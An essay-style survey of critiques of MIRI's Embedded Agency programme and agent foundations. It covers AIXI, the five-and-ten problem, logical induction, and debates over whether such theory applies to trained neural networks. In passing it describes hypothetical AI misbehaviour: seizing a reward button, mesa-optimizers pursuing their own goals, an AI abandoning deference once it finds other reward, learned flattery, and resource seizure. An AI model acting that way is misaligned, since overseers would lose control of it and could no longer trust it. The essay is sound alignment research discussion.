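# Critiques of the Embedded Agency research programme and of agent foundations' relevance to machine learning

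## What the Embedded Agency programme is and why its authors think it matters

The Embedded Agency programme is a research agenda in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their makers intend. It lists unsolved problems about embedded agents, meaning agents that are part of the world they act on, smaller than that world and made of the same kind of parts. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant set it out in 2018 in an illustrated online series. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to keep smarter-than-human AI from causing a catastrophe.

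The Embedded Agency programme belongs to a wider field, agent foundations, whose researchers look for a mathematical or conceptual theory of reasoning and agency as groundwork for alignment. Other alignment researchers have long disputed whether such a theory would help with today's AI, which companies build by training large neural networks on data instead of writing out rules for them.

### The agent outside its world

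The programme starts from a fault in the standard picture of a rational agent, which places the agent outside its environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), the paper version of the sequence, illustrates this picture with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through a screen and acts on it only through a controller. He is clever enough to hold every possible game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game.

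Alexei's mathematical counterpart is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, so that simpler worlds count for more. It discards the programs that contradict its observations so far and takes the action with the highest expected total reward over the rest. Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI achieves its rationality by being far bigger than the world it has to learn about, and by standing outside that world behind a clean agent–environment boundary with fixed inputs and outputs. No computer can run AIXI's calculation, even in principle, but they do not object to that, since theorists often learn from models that nobody could run.

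A real AI is like their second character, Emmy, who lives inside the environment she is trying to change. She has no fixed channels to it and is too small to hold a full model of it. She can think about and alter herself, and her parts obey the same physics as everything else. AIXI is both a contrast and a standard, because Demski and Garrabrant feel they understand how Alexei works and want to understand Emmy equally well.

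### The four problem areas

Each of Emmy's difficulties suggests an area of research, though the areas overlap a good deal.

The first is decision theory. Alexei chooses by trying each possible input to a function and keeping the one that scores highest. Emmy has no such function. Her choice is part of the world, which may also contain copies of her or people who can predict her. A card game shows why prediction matters. Alice draws a card, high or low with equal odds, and may show it to Bob, who then gives his honest probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, showing it costs her nothing. But if Alice is the sort of player who shows low cards, Bob will infer that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob's probability stays at one half and she loses 25 cents every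 time. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making its observations, so Alice keeps even a low card hidden. But her earlier self must foresee every situation she might meet, which an agent smaller than its world can't do.

This leads to the problem of embedded world-models. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a list of possible worlds and crosses off those that conflict with what it sees. Most guarantees about this method assume that the true world is on the list. That assumption can fail when the reasoner's model is part of the world it describes. For example, if you are mapping a road still under construction, and the builders will look at your map and then build to prove it wrong, you cannot draw an accurate map.

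Even an agent that knew the laws of physics and the starting state of the universe exactly might be unable to work out what follows. It would then face logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but take too much computation to work out. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for this, since an ideal Bayesian knows every consequence of its beliefs. Logical induction, an algorithm that Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, and improves those probabilities over time. The usual test of rational belief is that no bookmaker can offer you a set of bets on which you are sure to lose. Logical induction relaxes this test and requires protection only against bets that rest on quickly computable reasoning.

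Robust delegation concerns an agent that hands its goals on to something more capable, whether people building an AI or an AI improving itself. Imagine that AIXI's programmers press a reward button whenever they like what it does. A sufficiently clever agent will find that seizing the button pays better than pleasing the programmers. Demski and Garrabrant observe that one can try many ways of guarding the button and watch the agent work against each of them. The problem vanishes once the designer has the agent run its imagined plans through the existing reward mechanism, because that mechanism gives a poor score to a plan for tampering with it. What remains is the hard job of specifying the right goal. Any measurable stand-in for a goal tends to come apart from it under heavy optimisation, as when a coach picks basketball players purely by height. (Economists know this as Goodhart's law.)

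Subsystem alignment deals with conflict inside a single agent. An agent that builds houses might create a helper that cares only about stairs and might pursue them at the expense of the house. Such helpers can also appear by accident. A search through a rich enough space of programs may find one that does its own searching, for its own objective. Demski and Garrabrant call such a program a mesa-optimizer. They cite evolution as a precedent, since it selected for reproductive fitness but produced creatures that want other things. Testing does not fully solve the problem. Suppose a program must only ever print 1, and you can watch its output but cannot understand its code. In the worst case, the time you would need to watch it before trusting it grows faster with the program's length than any computable function.

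### The five-and-ten problem

The 5-and-10 problem, a puzzle from decision theory, shows what the programme's authors mean by a gap in understanding. An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Benja Fallenstein wrote up a version of the problem in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* after a MIRI workshop in December 2013, building on work by Vladimir Slepnev, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others.

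Demski and Garrabrant's version has two short programs, each with access to the other's code. The universe program pays out the amount the agent takes, either 5 or 10. The agent program spends a long time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. If the search runs long enough, the agent always finds such a proof and takes the 5, even though taking the 10 would pay more.

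Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if the agent takes 10, it gets 0". The argument is as follows.

1. Suppose that a proof of P exists.
2. The agent, searching long enough, finds it. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the 5.
3. The universe pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the 10. In standard logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true whatever follows it, so "if the agent takes 10, it gets 0" is true as well.
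5. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's own proof system can establish this, because steps 1 to 4 use only the two programs' code.
6. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, covers exactly this situation: if a system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then it can prove P. In symbols, with □ for "is provable", □(□P → P) → □P.
7. The supposition in step 1 is therefore no longer a supposition. A proof of P exists, the agent finds it and takes the $5.

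The agent believes that taking the $10 would have brought it nothing, and nothing refutes this belief because the agent never takes the $10. The proof contains no false statements. The error is using a logical "if" to stand for "what would happen if".

The obvious repairs don't quite work. Ordinary conditional probability does no better for an agent that is certain of its own choice, since the probability of any outcome given an action it knows it won't take is 0/0. If the built-in asymmetry is removed and the agent looks for the shortest proof about either bill, it takes the $10 in this simple universe, but an equivalent universe with more complicated code can make the self-fulfilling proof the shorter one again. One could also leave the agent slightly unsure of its own behaviour, but an agent that would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits will judge right turns by what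 happens to damaged agents.

Forcing the agent to try each action at random now and then gives it real experience, which helps in many cases but fails when other people can anticipate what the agent will do. For example, a security guard may benefit from stealing once, as an unpredictable experiment, but not from being known as a guard who steals.

People pick up the $10 without difficulty. To Demski and Garrabrant this suggests that human decision-making involves something that no formal theory yet captures.

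### What the work is for

Most of these problems are older than the 2018 sequence. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein grouped four of them under the name highly reliable agent design (HRAD): realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty, and Vingean reflection, or reasoning about agents more intelligent than oneself. Demski and Garrabrant say their programme largely reorganises that agenda.

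Soares and Fallenstein used chess to argue for this kind of theoretical research. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through the tree of possible moves. Nobody can build the whole tree, but without the idea of it, it would be hard to justify trusting a practical shortcut. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar theory for general intelligence. They granted that application has come before theory in many fields, but claimed that some of the theory has to come first when mistakes can kill people. They also thought it risky to leave this research to advanced AI systems, which might have reasons to deceive the people relying on them.

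MIRI later adopted the word "deconfusion" for research that aims to make a confusing subject clear enough to think about, rather than to produce a usable system. Nate Soares (2018) used infinity as an example in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. The best mathematicians of 1700 got confused when they tried to subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, but an ordinary student today does not, because later mathematicians worked out better concepts and passed them on. Soares thought "optimization" and "aiming" were still unclear in this way, and that he could not explain them himself without talking some nonsense. He worried because he thought AI developers could reach human-level AI by trial and error without clear versions of these concepts. He also admitted that the evidence for MIRI's progress consisted mostly of abstract arguments, with few working demonstrations.

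In *Comment on decision theory*, Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, wrote that puzzles about counterfactuals and coordination are evidence of holes in our understanding of "what high-quality reasoning is and how it works", and that MIRI wanted to fill those holes. He was trying to correct a common misreading that the purpose was to make AI systems "decision-theoretic". With enough trial and error, he argued, someone who knew no probability theory might build a machine that reasons about probabilities. But they would be "flying blind", unable to tell in advance which designs were promising or to trace a fault to its cause. Likewise, building a rocket is a very different job from discovering the law of gravitation, but it is much easier for someone who knows the law.

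On this view, the five-and-ten problem is not a prediction of how a future AI will malfunction. Demski and Garrabrant make the same point, and liken their work to science and most alignment research to engineering. They choose not to argue at length that alignment needs these particular insights, and present the problems as an intellectual puzzle.

The argument for relevance therefore has to come from elsewhere, and supporters have made different ones. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) distinguishes four. The most modest, called incidental utility, is that the research teaches us something useful about AI safety, for example about failures caused by a flawed decision procedure. Someone can accept this without thinking the research should take priority over other work. On the much stronger deconfusion case, there is no hope of aligning advanced AI without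 clearer concepts of agency, though these need not amount to an exact theory.

The two remaining cases do require an exact theory, one that stays reliable when people build further theory or engineering on top of it. In the precise-specification case, developers use the theory to build an agent from the ground up and can follow its reasoning. In the prediction case, they can use it to predict roughly what any agent will do, including an opaque neural network. Rice and Manheim compare this to the difference between "there exists" and "for all" in logic, since a builder needs the theory to cover one safe system while a predictor needs it to cover every system. They found no one at MIRI making the prediction case, although the alignment researcher John Wentworth has said he is working towards it.

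An earlier post by Issa Rice, *Plausible cases for HRAD work* (2020), presented the three stronger cases as alternatives. Given the premise that safety work on machine learning looks unpromising, any one of them would be enough to make HRAD the priority. Refuting the prediction case therefore doesn't refute the deconfusion case.

For the programme to matter as much as its strongest supporters believe, four things have to be true.

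1. A theory of ideal agents exists to be found. The deconfusion case needs less than this, since better concepts would do.
2. The theory describes the systems that people actually build. Either it fits whatever developers train, which critics doubt in the case of neural networks, or developers adopt methods that fit the theory. In 2018 MIRI was exploring the second route as well, with research into an alternative to the standard way of training such networks, before it changed strategy.
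3. Alignment cannot do without it. Soares and Fallenstein held that an aligned system has theoretical prerequisites beyond those of a misaligned one. The theory could be indispensable in this sense and still be only part of what alignment takes.
4. It arrives in time. Soares thought it "very possible" in 2018 that researchers could clear up enough of the confusion, and pass the results to the people who would need them, before anyone built human-level AI.

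## Whether a theory of ideal agents would describe trained neural networks

Developers build a neural network by choosing a structure and some training data. An automatic procedure then adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network does well at its task. Critics of agent foundations have given two reasons why a theory of ideal agents might not help with such a system: there may be no compact theory of reasoning, or there may be one that explains little about networks produced in this way.

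### Momentum and fitness

In the best-known case against expecting a compact theory, *Realism about rationality*, Ngo (2018) argued that intelligence is more like evolutionary fitness than momentum. Physicists can write a precise equation for momentum and prove things about it. Biologists rely on fitness just as heavily, but they cannot write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits. Ngo thought this was because fitness depends on almost everything about an organism's body, genes and surroundings, not because biologists had yet to find the equation.

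He calls the view that intelligence is more like momentum "realism about rationality". He suggested that people who hold this view find it natural to believe in an ideal decision theory, or in a single correct degree of belief for any given evidence, even for a reasoner with limited computing power. He did not accept AIXI as the simple and powerful theory in question, because it works by brute force. For the same reason, he would not call physics a simple and powerful description of biology.

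Ngo's main evidence was that intelligence looks messy wherever we find it, in people, animals and neural networks. He granted that messy human minds cope with many situations that evolution never prepared them for, which seems to favour the realist. But he replied that an animal can also thrive in a new habitat even if there is no formula for fitness. He offered these points to explain his outlook and did not claim to have proved it.

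Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, thought most of this argument was wrong. She replied that fitness is the expected number of descendants of an organism or gene, and that biologists routinely study it with mathematical models. She argued that we expect a fairly simple physics of planets to tell us which coastlines are possible, even though we don't expect a simple equation for the coastline of Africa, which is one arbitrary continent among many. Similarly, a theory of intelligence would describe the whole space of possible minds, though any particular mind could still be full of accidents. She also expected such a theory to exist because we rely on rationality to arrive at correct theories of everything else, including physics.

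Another commenter objected that algorithms do not get simpler as they get better. The standard method of multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps. A more complicated method takes about n^2.8, and methods that take about n^2.4 are more complicated still. Kosoy answered that either some reasonably simple algorithm comes close to the best achievable speed, or algorithms grow ever more complex as they improve, in which case mathematicians should be able to prove it. On this view, a theory of intelligence should likewise at least describe how ability depends on a program's length and computing time.

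This is a good answer to the claim that no theory exists, but it helps less with understanding a particular network. If better minds need longer and stranger programs, Kosoy's theory could be true and complete while a trained network remained as opaque as before. She thought deep learning was poorly understood because the field is young, not because it is opaque by nature, and pointed out that people built engines before they had thermodynamics.

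### What perfect rationality says about imperfect agents

Demski disliked Ngo's label because it didn't describe his own reasons. In a later review of the essay, he agreed that rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum. But he added that biologists find fitness important without worrying about exactly how real it is, and that their theory of evolution explains why organisms resemble one another. He wanted an equivalent theory for agents.

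Ngo accepted part of this and in 2020 restated the disagreement as one about how much we can learn from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence about the AI systems whose behaviour worries us. He distinguished between studying how a thing functions and studying its nature. Physicists, for example, worked out how voltage, current and resistance are related before anyone knew that electricity was a flow of electrons. He now believed that MIRI was trying to understand the nature of intelligence, and he did not object to that aim.

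He doubted that studying ideal cases was a good way to get there. Einstein learned a great deal by imagining extreme speeds, but it is much less clear that anyone would have discovered evolution by imagining organisms that live forever or have unlimited children. Fitness is a sensible concept, but "perfect fitness" probably isn't, and perfect rationality may be incoherent in the same way. If so, a theory of it would be a poor place to start.

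Demski replied that agent foundations had inherited the ideal from Bayesian decision theory and was trying to break it down. He gave the example of logical induction, whose main contribution, he thought, was to make rationality more bounded. That is fair, but he admitted that logical induction still needs massive computing power. Although it is less idealised than AIXI, it is still not close to anything a company could train.

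Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, thought the important question was how precise a theory of rationality could be. He argued that people build complicated things in layers, and that each layer must be reliable enough for people working above it to ignore its details. A programmer who adds two numbers in Python need not think about the underlying machine code. Search engines depend on logic gates, but nobody could explain a search engine in terms of logic gates alone. Shah expected any theory of rationality to be too imprecise to build further layers on. He thought such a theory might still provide interesting insights into closely related subjects, but that MIRI's research was so far from ordinary machine learning that only a precise theory would apply there.

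Demski cited kin selection, the theory of why animals help their relatives, as a substantial theory based on fitness. He also questioned whether high confidence requires precise predictions. Computer security experts rarely have an exact model of an attacker, and instead look for an argument that rests on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true. Shah replied that those assumptions must be about the system somebody actually builds, and that with an imprecise theory, one cannot state them for a neural network, let alone be sure of them.

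Shah's answer seems right for the more ambitious uses of the theory, which Rice and Manheim say require it to be exact. The answer still allows that better concepts could inform people's judgement without supporting any engineering. Demski's case depended less on the theory being precise than on his pessimism about the alternatives. He saw so little hope of aligning AI without this kind of understanding that he worked on it regardless.

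### AlphaGo, OpenAI Five and the Carnot engine

In the 2018 discussion under Bensinger's *Comment on decision theory*, Shah claimed with some confidence that UDT and logical induction "don't have much to do with understanding AlphaGo or OpenAI Five". AlphaGo is the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, and OpenAI Five was a team of networks that played the video game Dota 2. Shah said that standard ideas from machine learning would be more useful for understanding them. He claimed with less confidence that the same would hold for the first powerful AI systems and whatever agent foundations had produced by then.

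Daniel Filan, an AI researcher who later interviewed many people in the field for the podcast AXRP, agreed about UDT and logical induction. But he pointed out that similar older theories (probability theory, game theory and causal decision theory) had strongly influenced how people built such systems. He thought the question was whether the Embedded Agency programme could succeed as well as those theories had, and then be as influential.

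Filan is right about the history. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used to train these systems, aims for the highest expected total reward, a goal taken from probability and decision theory. Those older theories supplied the target of the training, but they do not explain what the finished network computes or why it selects one move over another. A successful theory of embedded agents might likewise give developers a better target while explaining little about the trained weights.

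Shah said that his forecast already covered Filan's scenario. If the programme succeeded and significantly influenced the first powerful systems, he would count himself wrong, but that would surprise him if those systems arrived soon. Researchers would have to find the theory, understand it in depth and use it to improve machine learning before somebody built powerful AI by other means. A short deadline leaves less time for each step and makes it more likely that the AI will be a messy product of deep learning. Shah added that if nobody can build powerful AI without agent foundations, little is lost by leaving the subject alone for now. The danger lies in the case where people can build it without the theory, which is also when the theory is least likely to fit.

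In the same thread, a commenter called gsastry asked whether an analogy with the Carnot engine might explain MIRI's confidence. The ideal heat engine that Sadi Carnot described in 1824 sets a limit on all real ones. An engine that takes in heat at temperature T₁ and releases it at a lower temperature T₂ can turn at most a fraction 1 − T₂/T₁ of that heat into work, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. Between boiling water and a room at 20°C, the limit is about 21 per cent. It holds for steam, petrol or any other engine, so an engineer can apply it without knowing how a particular engine works. If an ideal reasoner set a similar limit, we would know something about every network, however messy.

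gsastry also gave a reason to expect real systems to approach such an ideal. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Someone can charge it a small fee for each swap and lead it round in circles until its money runs out. Theorists call this a money pump. More capable agents should fall for it less often, and so should act more like ideal ones.

Shah agreed that advanced AI would be harder to exploit, and that people could probably describe its behaviour as maximising the expected value of some utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. But he did not accept that this function must be simple, or that the AI must choose actions by calculating the expected score of each one and picking the highest. A year later he described the neural networks of the time as collections of rules of thumb that training had selected because they tended to correlate with high reward. If that description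 is right, a theory of ideal agents would only mildly constrain a network's behaviour and would help little in explaining how the network produces it.

The Carnot comparison is also weak because Carnot's limit gives the maximum efficiency of an engine but can't be used to predict which boiler will burst. People who want to align AI mostly need to know about failures of that kind. The history also counts against the programme, since steam engines had been in use for about a century before Carnot explained their limits. Ngo used a similar comparison in AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), where he hoped that intelligence would become a more precise concept, as energy did after the industrial revolution had begun.

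Ngo has since moved closer to the people he once criticised. A commenter on his *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* (2026) objected that intelligence is probably too complicated for theories like those of physics. Someone, apparently Ngo, replied that physics looked too complicated before Newton, and life before Darwin, while conceding that some fields have stayed messy. It is hard to tell a messy subject from one that nobody understands yet. The reply also included evolution among the great simple theories, which is close to what Demski had told Ngo years before.

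In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), Ngo wrote that events had borne out alignment researcher Paul Christiano's forecast that human-level AI might need no fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. Developers, he wrote, had come much closer to human-level AI without learning anything fundamental about intelligence. Yet he was now excited about agent foundations as a way to align neural networks that other people build without using it. His change of mind rests on a hope about future theory, and he did not point to a network that existing theory had explained. A commenter on the retrospective, who had contributed to the field's early results, wrote that agent foundations has little connection to the AI now under development and called it an extremely fun branch of mathematics and philosophy.

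### Dewey's estimate and Soares's answer

Daniel Dewey's *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017) is the most careful attempt to quantify these questions. Dewey led work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder. He agreed with MIRI that AIXI and the standard decision theories are unsatisfying, that some mistakes in designing an advanced AI would be catastrophic, and that we should worry about any such system that nobody can describe well enough to trust, but he doubted that work on highly reliable agent design would provide that description.

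Dewey took the goal of HRAD to be a set of axioms that completely describes some aspect of reasoning. He had found no case of anyone using such a description to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system, or to design a system that avoided one. AIXI, the obvious candidate, did not seem to have been applicable to any real system. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered this a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI was promising. If the approach were going to work on advanced AI, he would have expected some early result to be useful on current AI.

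He suggested reasons why it might not be. Any practical system would have to approximate the axioms, and the approximation might lose the properties that made them attractive. This bears directly on the plan in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015), which was to find an idealised decision procedure for artificial systems to approximate. The concepts might also be the wrong ones. In principle, someone could describe a network that learns to predict its next input as an approximation to Solomonoff induction, the prediction method used in AIXI. That description might be correct but useless for finding out how the network works or when it will fail.

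Dewey tentatively estimated about a 25 per cent chance that HRAD would apply to advanced AI at all. Much of that came from the possibility that advanced AI would not resemble the machine learning of 2017. He also noted that few AI researchers were enthusiastic about the work, including the technical advisers whose judgement he trusted most. He did not treat their view as decisive, because few philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory either, and he believed it was a significant step forward in philosophy. Given both doubts, he estimated about a 20 per cent chance that mature HRAD work would significantly help developers build aligned AI if researchers did little other alignment work.

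Dewey was about 75 per cent confident that other approaches were more promising than HRAD, especially Christiano's idea of training AI to reason in ways that people approve of. If that succeeded, HRAD would have little to add, so he lowered his estimate for HRAD to about 10 per cent, which he called the figure that mattered for decisions.

Both estimates assume that HRAD reaches a high level of maturity. If the chance of that were 50 per cent, the 10 per cent estimate would fall to 5 per cent. Dewey still wanted some HRAD work supported, because few others would fund it and because he thought MIRI's more optimistic view had more than a 1 per cent chance of being right.

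Nate Soares replied in the comments on Dewey's post that AIXI had little influence because it mostly combined ideas that AI researchers already used, such as penalties for complexity and searches through trees of possible moves. He cited the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes as examples of useful basic theory. Machine learning researchers often justify a method by showing that it approximates Bayesian reasoning, and he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in a similar way. He also argued that any system that reasons realistically about the physical world must cope with logical uncertainty.

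That last argument does apply to neural networks. But a network can cope with logical uncertainty, as people do, without doing anything that resembles logical induction. Soares's examples also bear on a broader question than the one Dewey asked. Bayes's theorem is a rule for revising beliefs, and Turing defined what a machine can compute, but neither gave a complete description of a working AI system. The examples show that basic theory can be enormously useful to people who build AI, but not whether MIRI's kind of theory will be.

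One could object that Dewey's test is unfair to theories of this sort. In a reply to Ngo, included in a late 2021 discussion log between Shah and Yudkowsky, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky made the reasonable argument that we shouldn't judge probability theory by its bold predictions, as we judge Newtonian gravity. But Dewey did not insist on predictions made in advance. An explanation after the fact, or a single repair, would also have counted.

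### The five-and-ten problem in a network

The agent in the five-and-ten problem takes the $5 because it searches for proofs about its own action. Proof search is only one way of setting up such decisions. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by Soares and Fallenstein, pairs it with another method that uses graphical models.

AlphaGo never reasons about its own code, so Löb's theorem does not apply to its decisions. Its networks turn a board position into scores by a long series of multiplications and additions, and a separate search tries out moves on a simulated board. The rules of Go determine what would follow from each move, including the moves the program rejects.

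A system that learns by trial and error can still make a mistake that looks similar. Suppose it keeps an estimate Q of what each bill is worth, takes the bill with the higher estimate, and afterwards moves that estimate halfway towards the payment r it received:

Q ← Q + ½(r − Q)

Suppose the system starts with an estimate of 5 for the $5 bill and 0 for the $10 bill. It takes the $5 bill and receives 5, as estimated, so it changes nothing and keeps taking the $5 bill forever. Its estimate for the $10 bill stays at 0 because it never tries that bill. If the designer makes it try the other bill occasionally, the estimate for the $10 bill rises to 5 after one attempt and 7.5 after two, and from then on the system takes the $10 bill.

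The outcome is the same as in the five-and-ten problem, but this learner fails because it lacks experience, whereas the agent in the puzzle draws a false conclusion from a complete description of its world. Engineers already treat the learner's problem by having it occasionally choose at random, and they did not need Löb's theorem to discover the problem.

The puzzle is more relevant to a network that reasons about itself in words, or one that other people can predict by running a copy. Such a network might rule out an option because it expects never to choose it, and random trials help less when others respond to the policy behind them. Some difficulties of this sort remain even without proof search. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent built on logical induction that knows it will take $10 whatever a certain fact turns out to be. Before learning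 the fact, the agent may still want to commit to taking the $5, and would then prefer to run on a different decision theory.

So the theory can suggest a kind of mistake to look for. To meet Dewey's standard, someone would have to find a trained network that undervalues an option because it predicts its own refusal, then use the theory to correct it.

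## Whether AI can be aligned without solving these problems

A theory of embedded agents could be correct, and even describe neural networks, without being necessary for alignment. Critics have suggested that developers could instead build AI that defers to people, keep a learner from influencing its own training data, or have models judge their own behaviour. Most of these arguments predate the AI agents of 2026, whose behaviour provides some evidence about each.

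### Deference to human overseers

Christiano accepted much of the reasoning behind MIRI's worries. People solve hard problems partly by choosing what to think about, so he expected any AI that solves such problems to contain some goal-directed reasoning. He thought that if developers didn't build this in deliberately, training would probably produce it in a form that nobody understands. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about how researchers should respond.

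Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about reflective consistency. A decision theory is reflectively consistent if an agent that uses it sees no reason to replace it. Many decision theories have this property, and so do many priors, the probabilities a reasoner assigns before seeing any evidence. An agent that starts with a bad decision theory or prior may therefore keep it forever. As Christiano understood him, Yudkowsky wanted designers to give the agent the right ones at the start.

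Christiano proposed an act-based agent, an AI that takes the actions its overseers would approve of rather than pursuing a long-term goal of its own. Such an agent could start with the wrong decision theory and end up with the right one, because people would correct it. For example, an AI that negotiates for a company might give in to every threat because its decision theory counts only the harm from each refusal. If it is an act-based agent, its overseers can tell it to stop, and it will, even though giving in is still the right choice under its own theory.

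Christiano also thought designers had plenty of room for error. In a passage that Dewey quoted in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, he wrote that an AI needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that its user would not approve of being killed. He argued that an AI with a slightly wrong idea of what people want will still ask them what to do and avoid manipulating them, and that this will eventually lead it to the right idea.

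One objection is that a wrong decision theory could do serious damage before anyone corrects it. Researchers have already identified strange possibilities, such as blackmail by distant superintelligences, and there may be others. Christiano saw some merit in this, but thought that people could make such mistakes about as easily as an act-based AI could. He therefore considered the problems separate from AI and less urgent, unless our decisions about AI commit us for the long term. He also mentioned, without rebutting it, the objection that if we don't understand how effective decision-making works, the AI designs we do understand may lose out to designs we don't.

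In the comments on Dewey's post, Soares gave a reason to doubt that people can fix early mistakes later. In the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C made a small decision to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length. This is still a major source of security flaws. Programmers have known about the problem for decades, but too much software depends on the original choice to change it now.

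People should be able to change a deferential AI more easily than that, if its deference is sound. But an AI that defers only because its overseers control its reward may stop deferring if it finds another way to get the reward, which is a problem of robust delegation. Christiano's proposal removes the need to choose the right decision theory in advance, but it requires a reliable way to train deference.

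Christiano wanted researchers to begin with prosaic alignment, which means aligning AI built with known machine-learning techniques, without assuming new insight into the nature of intelligence. Nobody knew how to align even the reinforcement-learning systems of the time. New techniques might bring new difficulties, but he thought it was much easier to work on a problem with a concrete system in mind, and that the work would matter far more if powerful AI arrived soon. By Christiano's account, Yudkowsky expected the worst difficulties to come from future techniques and thought it futile to try to align systems built with existing ones. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky had avoided the most plausible scenario for deep learning, in which developers use reinforcement learning to teach an AI how to think.

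### Dai's doubts about the alternative

Dewey had rated Christiano's approach above HRAD. Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, replied that Christiano's approach might look better only because fewer people had criticised it. He estimated that MIRI's approach had received at least ten times as much discussion online, and Christiano seemed to be the only person working on his own approach. Dai considered Christiano's approach one of the most promising available, but thought it was much too early to use it as a reason to value MIRI's work less.

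Christiano answered that his approach was easier to criticise because it was more concrete, and that he was already writing code for people to examine. He also argued that his difficulties would recur in MIRI's agenda. A system based on logical induction learns from experience, so it can be unreliable in much the same way as a neural network. His approach also required a way to break hard thinking into small steps, which he called capability amplification. A person would work with several copies of an AI on questions that neither could handle alone. MIRI would need to break thinking down further, into steps simple enough for a computer to carry out without human judgement. Christiano thought that if the two agendas shared these difficulties, researchers should work on them before decision theory or logical uncertainty.

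Dai disagreed that the tasks were so similar. MIRI wanted to design an agent that could safely use any amount of computing power, whereas Christiano started with a person who had only a short time to work. A solution to MIRI's problem might be to search every plan for the one that scores highest on the agent's utility function, which would not help a person who doesn't have a utility function.

Dai also worried that overseers who forbid their AI to use some dangerous technique may lose to a rival who allows it. He thought HRAD might at least let developers lead the field away from designs that nobody understands. Another commenter replied that either approach could in principle achieve this, but that both were very unlikely to. Christiano said that he would like his systems to be competitive but that his approach did not strictly require it. He added that a fair comparison should judge both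 approaches against the same goal.

Dai's point about scrutiny is a good reason to be less confident in Christiano's approach, but not to be more confident in MIRI's. By 2023, AI companies were using a simpler method than Christiano's, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. They had not deployed capability amplification, so his full proposal still had not had a proper test.

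### A fixed dataset and a model with inputs

Some people have tried to restore the boundary between agent and environment that the Embedded Agency programme removed. When people rate a model's own answers, the model affects the data it learns from. It might learn, for example, that flattery earns better ratings than accuracy. Training adjusts the network's weights w to reduce the average error on a dataset D(w), which itself depends on w, so one way to reduce the error is to change the data. If developers choose all the data beforehand, D is fixed and the network can reduce its error only by fitting the data better. In 2023 one advocate of training on a fixed set of text, scored according to human preferences, claimed that this method dissolved the problem of embedded agency by creating an agent–environment boundary that worked in the real world.

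The claim is too strong. Another participant in the same discussion pointed out that embedded agency is a mismatch between theories that place agents outside the world and real agents, which are inside it. A fixed dataset removes one way this mismatch could cause harm, but only during training. A model that works on long projects may have to keep learning as it works, as people do.

Michael Cohen, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI, offer a more careful defence of boundaries in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025). They consider an AI that learns only to imitate people. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an AI that did so would be a very poor imitation.

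One argument against Cohen and Hutter is close to the reasoning that Christiano accepted. To predict people well, an AI must decide what to think about. The part that decides this has the goal of predicting accurately, and might seize resources to achieve it. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part will probably never learn that its choices affect the outside world. Everything it has done so far has had visible effects only inside the current computation. A model limited to those effects explains its whole experience and is simpler than one that also includes effects on the Earth.

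Cohen and Hutter argue that a model used for choosing must have inputs and outputs, even though the world has none. To choose between actions, an agent must know what would happen if it took each one, so its model has to return an answer for every action under consideration. A defender of the programme might object that any good model of the Earth already contains the computer and everything it does. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a model contains only what the computer actually does, not what would happen if it did something else. They deny that giving the model inputs and outputs is a "mistaken, dualistic, philosophical hang-up" that a better understanding of embeddedness could fix.

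Their point works well against the five-and-ten problem. The agent in that puzzle relies on proofs because it has no function that takes an action and returns a payment. If it had a function f with f(5) = 5 and f(10) = 10, it would take the $10.

But an agent also has to know what the input should represent. Suppose Alice, in the card game, has drawn a low card, and Bob expects her never to show her cards. If the input is this single action, the model predicts that she will lose nothing by showing the card and 25 cents by hiding it, so she shows it. If the input is her policy, never showing a card has the lower average loss, so she hides it. Cohen and Hutter themselves say that the physics inside a model does not determine how its inputs connect to the rest. Decision theorists disagree about that connection, so the need for inputs does not solve their problem.

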